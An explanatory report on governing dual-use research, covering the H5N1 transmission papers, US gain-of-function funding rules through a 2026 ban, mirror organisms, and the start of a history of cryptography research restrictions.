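The true death rate was uncertain. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute between the virologist Peter Palese, who argued that the official count missed people with mild infections, and Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley, who thought that blood surveys supported a rate of 30 to 80%. Even a rate far below 59% could be alarming. If health services had missed ten mild infections for every confirmed case, about 5% of those infected would have died, compared with the usual estimate of about 2.5% for the 1918 flu, which killed around 50 million people.

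Virologists did not know whether H5N1 could ever spread easily between mammals. If it could not, governments might be spending too much on preparing for an H5N1 pandemic. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison both investigated the question with NIH funding.

Both groups used ferrets, whose respiratory system closely resembles a human's. Virologists generally assume that a flu virus that spreads through the air between ferrets could do the same between people, although this is not certain. Both groups produced modified viruses that spread this way between ferrets after relatively few genetic changes. The experiments could not show how likely those changes were in nature, and they were not designed to measure how easily the viruses spread or how deadly they were.

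Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Kawaoka wrote in January 2012 that his own virus had not killed any ferrets and was no more dangerous than the strain that caused the fairly mild 2009 pandemic.

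### Why the useful finding was also the dangerous one

The papers were valuable because they showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals and identified some of the changes involved. These findings could help both health agencies and someone trying to cause a pandemic.

| Part of the papers | Use in public health | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The general conclusion | A reason to prepare vaccines and watch for outbreaks | Shows that such a virus is possible |
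| The genetic changes | Warning signs to look for in viruses from birds and people | Shows which changes to make |
| The experimental details | Lets other scientists check and extend the work | Helps someone repeat it |

Removing the details from the papers was an attempt at redesign, in the sense used for CFCs. It would have worked if the general conclusion had provided most of the benefit and the details most of the danger. But the hazard came from the core capability, because surveillance laboratories needed the details to know which changes to look for, and removing them would also have removed much of the papers' value to those laboratories.

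The modified viruses already existed, and one might escape by accident. Editing the papers could not remove this second danger, and publication could add to it if more laboratories repeated the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board also considered accidents but was at first more worried about deliberate misuse.

### The request to remove details

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the American government on research that people could misuse. The government created it in 2004, after a National Research Council report listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, including any that made a pathogen more transmissible. Since at least 2004, scientists had said publicly that they wanted to make a form of H5N1 that could spread between people. Yet the United States had no general policy for overseeing such work, as Epstein (2025) notes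 in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The board saw the papers only after the researchers had finished the experiments and submitted their results to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

In 2005 the board had supported full publication of two papers on the 1918 flu virus. This time it unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. NIH announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011. It was not binding, because the board had no legal power over the authors or the journals.

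In a January 2012 article, reprinted by the National Academies, board members explained that the possible harm was unusually large and the world was poorly prepared for it. They called the dispute "another Asilomar-type moment" and wanted a wide discussion before anyone released the details. But the Asilomar precautions were designed to keep microbes inside a laboratory and did not cover how to restrict access to a written paper.

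Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on 20 January. They would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other American agencies agreed to observe the pause, but it did not apply to researchers elsewhere who had not signed.

### Why selective sharing failed

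The journals would consider publishing shortened papers only if flu researchers and health agencies could get the full versions. American officials promised to look for a secure way to share them but had not found one by March.

Export law was one obstacle to keeping the information from attackers while sharing it with the scientists it was supposed to help. American rules normally exempt basic research, but only if scientists share the results freely. According to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), the exemption stopped applying once the authors agreed to limit access, so they could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad. Foreign experts invited to the board's next meeting could read the papers only under special American and Dutch licences, and had to return their copies.

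The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva in February to consider the practical problems. Someone would have to choose the recipients, send them the details securely and make sure they kept them secret. The recipients would be scattered across many countries, and a single leak would defeat the scheme. If, hypothetically, 200 laboratories each had a 1% chance of leaking the details in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 87%.

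Participants also noted that the researchers had used familiar techniques, so knowledgeable scientists could probably work out the missing details. The group concluded that removing details was not workable for these two papers, given how urgently health agencies needed the information. It preferred full publication after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

WHO also had its own reason to oppose secrecy. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, its members had agreed that countries would share flu viruses and receive some of the resulting benefits. A country that supplied samples and was then refused the findings might stop sending them. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* that Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thought this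 concern and the large number of scientists at the meeting had tilted it against restrictions.

The American government could in theory have classified the results. Since 1985 its policy had been to leave basic research unrestricted or, if national security required control, to classify it. But classification would have done little good, because one group was Dutch and many of the people who needed the results worked abroad. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (November 2012) acknowledged that there was still no option between open publication and tight restriction.

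### The board changes its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on both sides. The majority decided that neither virus appeared to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. Fouchier had clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. The majority also cited new evidence from the field that the genetic changes were relevant to surveillance, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. But they opposed publishing anything that would help someone make a virus with both traits.

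The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus was about as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, and that his paper could soon help someone misuse it. They doubted that the benefits would arrive as quickly. Natural viruses might adapt differently, so focusing on the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. They also thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

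The case for waiting was stronger because publication is irreversible, while the journals could still have published a withheld paper a year later. Waiting also carried a risk, since a natural pandemic might have begun while laboratories lacked information that could have helped them detect it.

Neither side could put reliable numbers on these risks. Suppose a pandemic would kill 50 million people. Publication would cause 500 deaths on average if it raised the chance of an attack causing such a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, but only five if it raised the chance by 1 in 10 million. Better surveillance might save that many lives in either case by making a natural pandemic slightly less likely. The board could study the virus, but it had no good way to estimate how many people might be both willing and able to misuse it.

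The vote also does not clearly show that the board preferred full publication to the December plan. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told WRVO that officials had said they could not legally or securely share the details with only some people. That seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, which WRVO describes as a big reason for the change. Osterholm, another board member, accused NIH of choosing an agenda and speakers that favoured a reversal. CIDRAP, which Osterholm directed, covered the accusation in *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, so he was not a disinterested party.

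The American government accepted the new advice in April. Collins wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) that the information had clear value for public health and had to reach the people who could use it. He added that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work.

### The Dutch export licence

The American dispute had surprised the Dutch government, and officials saw export control as their only legal means of intervening. A 2009 European Union regulation requires a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU, even by email, and the list includes highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes the Dutch licence requirement as the first time a European government had made a scientist get a licence before submitting a paper to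 an international journal.

Fouchier explained that once he formally submitted the revised paper, *Science*, as an American journal, would have a constitutional right to publish it. The Dutch government therefore had to act before he sent it.

Fouchier argued that the regulation exempted his work as basic scientific research. In mid-April he said he would submit the paper without a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence before the end of the month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

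Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence, so the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeals court did not decide whether the exemption for basic research covered work like his.

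The government also had no established way to approve anything between blocking the export and allowing full publication. Enemark proposes a permit that would let scientists send sensitive findings to selected recipients. This would deal with part of the legal problem, but governments would still have to choose the recipients and trust them to keep the findings secret.

### The end of the pause

The researchers extended their 60-day pause to about a year. Three leading flu researchers then argued that the conditions for resuming were in place in some countries and nearly in place in others. Shortly afterwards, in January 2013, the original 39 signatories and one more scientist declared the pause over. No outside body had to agree, which is a weakness of a voluntary pause, but this one had given governments time to write rules.

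The American government had introduced a broader policy in March 2012. It required federal agencies to review research they funded if it involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and might produce certain effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. The policy would have covered both H5N1 projects if it had existed when the scientists proposed them.

In February 2013 the US health department added stricter conditions for funding work that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. The virus had to be one that could arise naturally, the research had to address a question important to public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it. Epstein considers the first condition the most important. If a virus would never arise in nature, studying it offers little protection, and the research itself may be the only likely source of an outbreak.

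Another condition was that scientists expected to share the results widely. If officials thought the findings would be too dangerous to publish, they were supposed to refuse funding before the experiment began. That avoided the need for a system of selective sharing, but only when the department funded the research and someone could predict the results.

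## Gain-of-function research: from the 2014 funding pause to the 2026 ban

The American health department's conditions of February 2013 covered only bird flu research that the department funded. Over the next 13 years the government extended its control to other pathogens, but it still relied mainly on being the largest funder. It paused some grants, examined a few proposals closely and, in July 2026, stopped funding what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function research".

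### The 2014 pause

Several accidents at government laboratories in 2014 made officials more cautious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox virus also turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they reminded officials that good laboratories make basic mistakes.

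In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

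An agency could exempt a project from the pause if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. When the pause ended in December 2017, Sara Reardon reported in *Nature* that NIH had exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS work shows why a broad pause needs exceptions. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test drugs had to alter either the mice or the virus. Adapting the virus to infect mice is, strictly speaking, gain-of-function research.

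### Estimates of the risk

The pause was meant to give the government time to weigh the risks against the benefits. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby made the best-known attempt to quantify the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started with records from American high-containment laboratories, which had reported four worker infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They then used outbreak models to put the chance that one worker infected with a highly transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic at 5 to 60%.

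| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Deaths in such a pandemic | about 20 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The high estimate is 700 times the low one because it assumes a chance of spread ten times higher and a death toll 70 times higher. The death toll depends on whether an enhanced virus would kill 1% or 60% of the people it infected.

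Ron Fouchier, whose group had made one of the H5N1 viruses, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He calculated that an infected worker at his laboratory in Rotterdam would pass the virus on less than once in 33 billion years. Even if every such case led to 1.4 billion deaths, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year.

The two sides disagreed mostly about the chance of an infection escaping. Fouchier objected that the infections in the American records involved bacteria and a fungus, not flu viruses, and that his laboratory had precautions the average one lacked. Its staff worked with sealed equipment, were vaccinated and had antiviral drugs at hand. He multiplied the general infection rate by a reduction factor for each precaution.

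This is reasonable only if the precautions fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has five, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all five fail once in 100,000 times. But if a single cause, such as an infection that nobody notices, defeats all of them once in 1,000 times, the combined risk can't be lower than one in 1,000, however many more precautions the laboratory adds. A figure as small as one in 33 billion years assumes that such causes almost never occur. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may overstate the risk, because it applies an average rate to laboratories that are probably better than average and assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread well among people.

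A thousand laboratory-years without a pandemic would not be enough to show that Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper figure is too high. As a rule of thumb, if no pandemic starts in *n* laboratory-years, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per laboratory is below about 3/*n*. For a thousand laboratory-years, that limit is 0.3%, three times their upper figure.

Experts disagree about whether this kind of research has ever caused an outbreak or illness. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found no source that identified one as definitely resulting from such research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed knew of none. The eighth considered it proven "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while one of the other seven thought a laboratory accident was possible but a natural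 origin was also plausible. If the eighth expert is right, the low estimates are badly wrong, but the evidence so far has not persuaded most of the others.

### Four reviews under the 2017 framework

In January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told agencies how to review experiments likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The term meant, roughly, a germ that laboratory work had made more transmissible or virulent and that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness. The health department adopted its own version of the guidance that December, which ended the pause, but no other agency adopted one.

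The health department reviewed a proposal only if a funding agency such as NIH decided that it might qualify and referred it. A department panel then considered the risks, the benefits and whether a safer method could answer the same question. *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's emergency preparedness agency, ASPR, lists every proposal the panel examined before the framework ended.

| Referred | Project | Result |
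|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could become airborne | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | How bird flu spreads between mammals | Funded with changes |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza centres | Enhancement work removed, the rest funded |
| 2024 | Not disclosed | Not funded |

The first two had already lost money for their riskier experiments during the 2014 pause, and had used it for other research instead.

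Four referrals in about seven years is very few. Over much the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving a separate list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to GAO. Most of those had nothing to do with making a pandemic virus, so the comparison is little help in judging how many referrals there should have been. But it indicates that much depended on the first decision, whether to refer a project at all, which the agency that wanted to fund the work made itself.

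The most controversial of these decisions concerned the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Using NIH money, researchers there gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins, which viruses use to attach to cells, of eight other coronaviruses. The modified viruses could infect human cells. Critics argue that the 2014 pause should have stopped the work and that the 2017 framework should have caught it. Defenders answer that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced that ability. NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied. The two sides disagree about what counts as enhancement, and a vague definition makes it easier for whoever applies the rule to interpret it in their own favor.

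In 2023, GAO examined the framework and advised the department to adopt standard terms for identifying proposals and to explain its reviews to the public. By December 2025 the department had done neither.

### The 2024 policy and the executive order

In May 2024 OSTP issued a policy to replace the 2017 guidance and two older policies. It had two categories of research. The first covered experiments on a longer list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, which would need review by the laboratory's institution and the agency funding the work. The second covered experiments involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which would also need approval from the agency's parent department. The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

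On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, but the replacement took 441. In the meantime it was unclear whether the older rules still applied, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out in July 2025.

The order also required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In June 2025 NIH ended its support for such work by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. Forty projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. Tuberculosis is deadly, but scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. NIH later suspended some antibody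 studies that used no live pathogen.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH announced it on 28 July. It replaces lists of pathogens with a two-part definition that can apply to any microbe or toxin that harms people, animals, plants or the environment. A project has to meet both parts.

The first part lists seven outcomes. Most of them overlap with questions in ordinary medical research, as the examples on the right are meant to show.

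| Outcome in the policy | A harmless reason to study something similar |
|---|---|
| Makes the agent more harmful | Finding out which genes cause disease |
| Weakens immunity or a vaccine's effect | Checking whether a vaccine will protect against new variants |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Seeing how soon resistance to a new antibiotic appears |
| Makes it more stable or easier to spread | Learning what changes to watch for in nature |
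| Changes which species or tissues it infects | Giving mice a human disease to test a drug |
| Makes people, animals or plants more susceptible | Understanding why some patients become sicker |
| Recreates an eradicated or extinct agent | Learning why the 1918 flu was so deadly |

The second part is that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and the loss of trade in an important farm product. Harm from information also counts, so a paper could qualify even if the microbe never escaped the lab.

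Federal agencies may not fund a project that meets both parts and seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes. If a project only "could potentially" produce such an outcome, agencies may fund it after an independent review. If experts would consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, neither rule applies.

The 2026 policy does not say how probable a dangerous outcome must be to count as a substantial risk. If experts put the chance at 20%, one official might refuse to fund the project while another might send it for review. That disagreement would have mattered less under the 2017 framework, because the panel could approve a dangerous experiment if it was valuable enough. The two bird flu projects approved in 2018 would probably be ineligible now.

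The policy is also unclear about how benefits count. Its opening says that such research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. This weighing has no obvious purpose unless a large enough benefit can take a project outside the definition, in which case the ban is closer to a risk-benefit test than it first appears.

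### Review and penalties

A scientist who applies for federal money must certify in writing whether the project might qualify. The university or company must also certify the application, and a committee of at least five qualified people helps assess the risks of borderline work. If the funding agency is still interested, it sends the proposal to a single government-wide review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. In an emergency, or when national security is at stake, the review can take 30 days or less.

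NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer assess their own work. The change improves on the 2017 system only in part, because the review body advises the agency, which still makes the decision. The review body also relies on scientists and agencies to identify borderline projects, although it may audit up to a quarter of the certificates that report no concern.

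The policy allows agencies to fund potentially dangerous gain-of-function research after review. Each of these borderline projects needs a plan for reducing its risks, but the policy's definitions specify that this is not a plan for carrying out dangerous or *potentially* dangerous gain-of-function research. The most sensible interpretation is that reviewers should change the experiment until it is no longer potentially dangerous, but then it is unclear what they are approving.

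If a funded experiment turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that fail to recognise or report such a result can lose their current federal grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. An institution that breaks the rules can also face a claim that it obtained government money by fraud.

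These penalties may discourage much more than the research they target. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal life sciences grants and is considering a project worth $1 million a year for five years. If the project has a 1% chance of leading to the maximum penalty, the expected loss is $10 million (1% of $200 million a year for five years), twice what the project would bring in, so a cautious administrator would turn it down. Agencies may rarely impose the maximum, but universities have to decide before they know how strict the agencies will be.

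### Mirror organisms

The policy also bans funding for creating mirror organisms, which it treats as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of its main building blocks, left-handed amino acids for proteins and right-handed sugars for DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

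Nobody has made a mirror cell, a cell whose molecules are mirror images of those found in nature. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had wanted to build mirror cells, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might not affect mirror bacteria either. The scientists thought building a mirror cell was at least a decade away.

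The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror molecules, which makes mirror organisms dangerous but might also make a mirror-image drug last longer in a patient. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules without a living cell, so a ban on mirror organisms gives up little of the medical value known today. By the test used here, mirror life is closer to a by-product hazard than most gain-of-function research is, and it is easier to prohibit because nobody's existing career or business depends on it. Some scientists nevertheless consider a ban premature, and 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet passed a law against making mirror life.

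### Private and computational work

The ban applies to federal money, so a company that pays for its own experiments can still do them, although other laws on dangerous pathogens may apply. The policy only "strongly encourages" such companies to adopt similar controls and says that refusing could affect their chances of getting federal money later. A university that receives federal life sciences grants must look for dangerous projects funded by others and report them every year, but the policy does not forbid those projects outright.

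This gap is large if private laboratories do much of the work. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector. Most of that research probably does not involve enhancing viruses, and nobody publishes a figure for the part that does. Stopping all dangerous work would require new legislation, according to the policy, which leaves a group of officials to consider such legislation.

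The policy also does not cover most purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents. It applies if a proposal includes plans to make the agent physically, or if the project involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) focuses on the group OSTP will convene to follow developments where biology meets artificial intelligence.

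There are good reasons to treat a design differently from a virus. A design cannot infect anybody, and the software that produced it may also help to develop vaccines. But the new policy treats information as potentially dangerous, and a published design that works could be as useful to an attacker as a laboratory result.

Making the DNA is a possible point of control between the two. On 13 November 2026 NIH published guidance on a separate policy for companies that sell synthetic DNA. From July 2027, researchers with federal grants must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening rules, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. From October 2027 the same will apply to machines that make DNA in the laboratory. This rule also depends on the customer's federal funding, but it may reach further in practice, because a supplier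 that screens orders for federally funded customers has less reason to skip the checks for everyone else.

### Guidance so far

Much depends on guidance that agencies were supposed to write after the policy came out. They had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue the guidance. The guidance deadline is not entirely clear, because another passage in the policy gives them 180 days.

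Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to watch for guidance when it last updated its list in mid-November. In early December ASPR announced that a federally funded research centre would administer the review body, but details were still to come. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects suspended in 2025 would remain suspended until both the guidance and the review body were in place. Some projects have therefore been suspended for about a year and a half without a decision on whether they are dangerous.

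### Reactions to the ban

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, health department officials describe it as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

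Many scientists disagree that the policy is clear. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for years, thinks it could be both too loose and too strict, depending on how officials apply it. For example, a laboratory might grow tuberculosis bacteria with a new antibiotic to see how resistance develops. That work deliberately seeks one of the seven outcomes, so whether it is allowed depends on the possible consequences. An official who thinks of a resistant strain spreading through a city would ban it, while one who thinks of the slow pace of tuberculosis and the other drugs available would allow it without any review. Meanwhile, a scientist working on a far more dangerous virus could certify that serious consequences were unlikely and might never face an audit.

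Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and believes the policy is intended to discourage all research on infectious disease. Its exemption for developing essential medical products gives some reason to doubt this, but the policy could discourage research unintentionally. Gronvall also points out that researchers run experiments because they do not know the results, so they cannot always predict a dangerous one. The policy partly addresses this by requiring researchers to stop and report unexpected results, but it still penalises them for failing to recognise one.

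The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the effort to raise standards abroad but wanted the government to spend more on safe laboratories and training instead of prohibiting research. Safer laboratories and better training would reduce accidents but do little to prevent someone from misusing a published result.

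### Could safer methods replace the experiments?

CFCs became easier to ban as manufacturers developed other ways to cool food and clean circuit boards. Lipsitch and fellow epidemiologist Alison Galvani made a similar argument about flu research in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Using the same 0.2% yearly rate, they calculated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have almost a 20% chance of at least one infected worker. They argued that researchers should not impose such a risk on the public if safer work could provide the same benefits.

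Critics of gain-of-function research thought safer experiments could often answer the same questions. Scientists can study a single viral protein without a live virus, or compare natural strains that spread among people with strains that do not. They can also disable parts of a virus to see which ones matter, which makes it weaker instead of stronger. Other researchers have suggested altering the laboratory animal instead of the virus. Money could also go to vaccines that work against many strains, which would be useful even if nobody predicted the next strain.

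Defenders of the riskier experiments reply that safer methods supply clues but not proof. A protein that binds well to human cells in a dish may not help the whole virus spread, because the virus also has to survive in the air, infect the nose and throat, and copy itself quickly enough to be passed on. As the Congressional Research Service summarises their argument, only a gain-of-function experiment can prove that a natural virus could acquire the ability to cause a pandemic. The health department's panel partly agreed, finding that no safer method would answer the same question equally well for the two projects it approved in 2018.

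However, that finding depends heavily on what counts as "the same question". Making a particular bird flu virus airborne in mammals is plainly the most direct way to learn whether it can become so. But if the question is how to prepare for a flu pandemic, the experiment has many alternatives, and some of them would help whichever virus caused it.

The evidence on practical benefits is also divided. GAO found general agreement that the research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect and spread, but the experts it interviewed split four to four on whether that knowledge had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One supporter said researchers had used such methods to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly for vaccine tests. An opponent answered that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, not viruses made in a laboratory. Supporters can also fairly reply that basic research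 often takes many years to become useful.

Substitutes for live enhanced viruses seem good enough for much of the work that leads to vaccines and drugs, but weaker for predicting how a virus will evolve. The case for using the live viruses is therefore strongest for a small number of questions. Allowing those few experiments under strict review would sacrifice less knowledge than a ban, but it would also mean accepting a small chance of a very large disaster, and no one has yet estimated that chance well.

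### Rules in other countries

Some countries regulate laboratories directly, regardless of who funds them. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for most work with microbes that cause human disease, including work in private companies. In Britain, a laboratory needs consent from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before starting the riskier kinds of work with genetically modified microbes. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, classifies biotechnology research by risk. Only organisations established in China may do high- and medium-risk research, and they need official approval or registration.

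None of these laws specifically bans gain-of-function research, but each would cover private laboratories that the American policy does not. Licensing also gives a government a list of who is doing what work. However, safety inspectors who are good at judging air filters and training records may not be well placed to decide whether an experiment is worth doing.

There is no equivalent international system. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors. A strict rule in one country can therefore push research into another. The United States tries to limit this by refusing to fund foreign laboratories with weak oversight, but a laboratory with its own funding can ignore the policy.

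### Did any of the rules reduce the risk?

There is good evidence that the American rules changed what scientists did. The 2014 pause shifted funding away from some experiments, and the 2017 panel altered two projects and stopped part or all of two others. If those experiments could have caused a pandemic, not doing them presumably reduced the risk, unless someone else did them instead. Nobody has shown how much the overall risk fell.

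Most of the information needed to find out is missing. Laboratories report accidents to different agencies depending on the microbe and the funding source, some accidents are recorded only in the institution's own files, and no one collects all the reports. The 2026 policy will require the review body to publish yearly reports on its recommendations, and NIH has proposed that institutions publish their incident reports, which would help.

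Even with complete records, it would take a long time to tell whether a rule had reduced laboratory infections. About 190 American organisations had registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment in 2020. If each had one such laboratory, a decade would provide 1,900 laboratory-years of data. At the infection rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, about four workers would be infected in that time. A rule that halved the rate would reduce that to two, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

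## Cryptography: attempts to restrict research, 1975 to 2026

Cryptography research is harder for a government to restrict than virology, which usually requires a secure laboratory and a grant, both of which a government can withhold. A cryptographer can work with a computer and some paper, and the result may be a few pages of mathematics. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried in the late 1970s to limit what academics published about making codes. According to several news reports, it also tried in 2026 to limit what AI companies learned about breaking codes.

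### How encryption works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The scrambling method, called a cipher, is usually public. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the cipher, so secrecy depends entirely on the key.

In a symmetric cipher, the sender and the recipient use the same key. The most common is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the American government adopted in 2001. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, or binary digits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

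Two sides using a symmetric cipher must first agree on a secret key, which is awkward for a bank and a customer who have never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed a way around this, called public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. This requires a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse.

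The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical one, now called RSA after their initials. It uses the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is hard. With tiny numbers it works like this:

- The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3.
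- To send the message "4", the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
- The recipient works out 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

The private key is 7. The recipient found it by looking for a number that, when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. The 20 comes from (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). An eavesdropper who sees only 33 must first split it into 3 and 11. This is quick for 33, but Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, an article from the early 1980s, described splitting a random 100-digit number as essentially infeasible. A computer of the time could check within 15 seconds whether a 50-digit number was prime. RSA now normally uses products of more than 600 digits because computers and factoring methods have improved.

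Public-key methods also provide digital signatures. The owner of a private key uses it to sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A web browser, for example, checks a signature to confirm it has reached the real bank, then uses a symmetric cipher for the rest of the session.

A thief who intercepts an encrypted conversation must do the same calculation to read it as a police officer with a warrant or a spy working for a friendly government. A cipher strong enough to keep out the thief therefore keeps out the others too, unless the designer adds a separate way in for the authorities.

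### The 1977 letter

The NSA's dealings with outside researchers began in June 1975 with a rumour that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. A researcher who worked with the agency and had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American basic research, made this claim to an NSF official. The official held up new grants in the field while lawyers checked. They found no such law, and the NSA's own legal office knew of none, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

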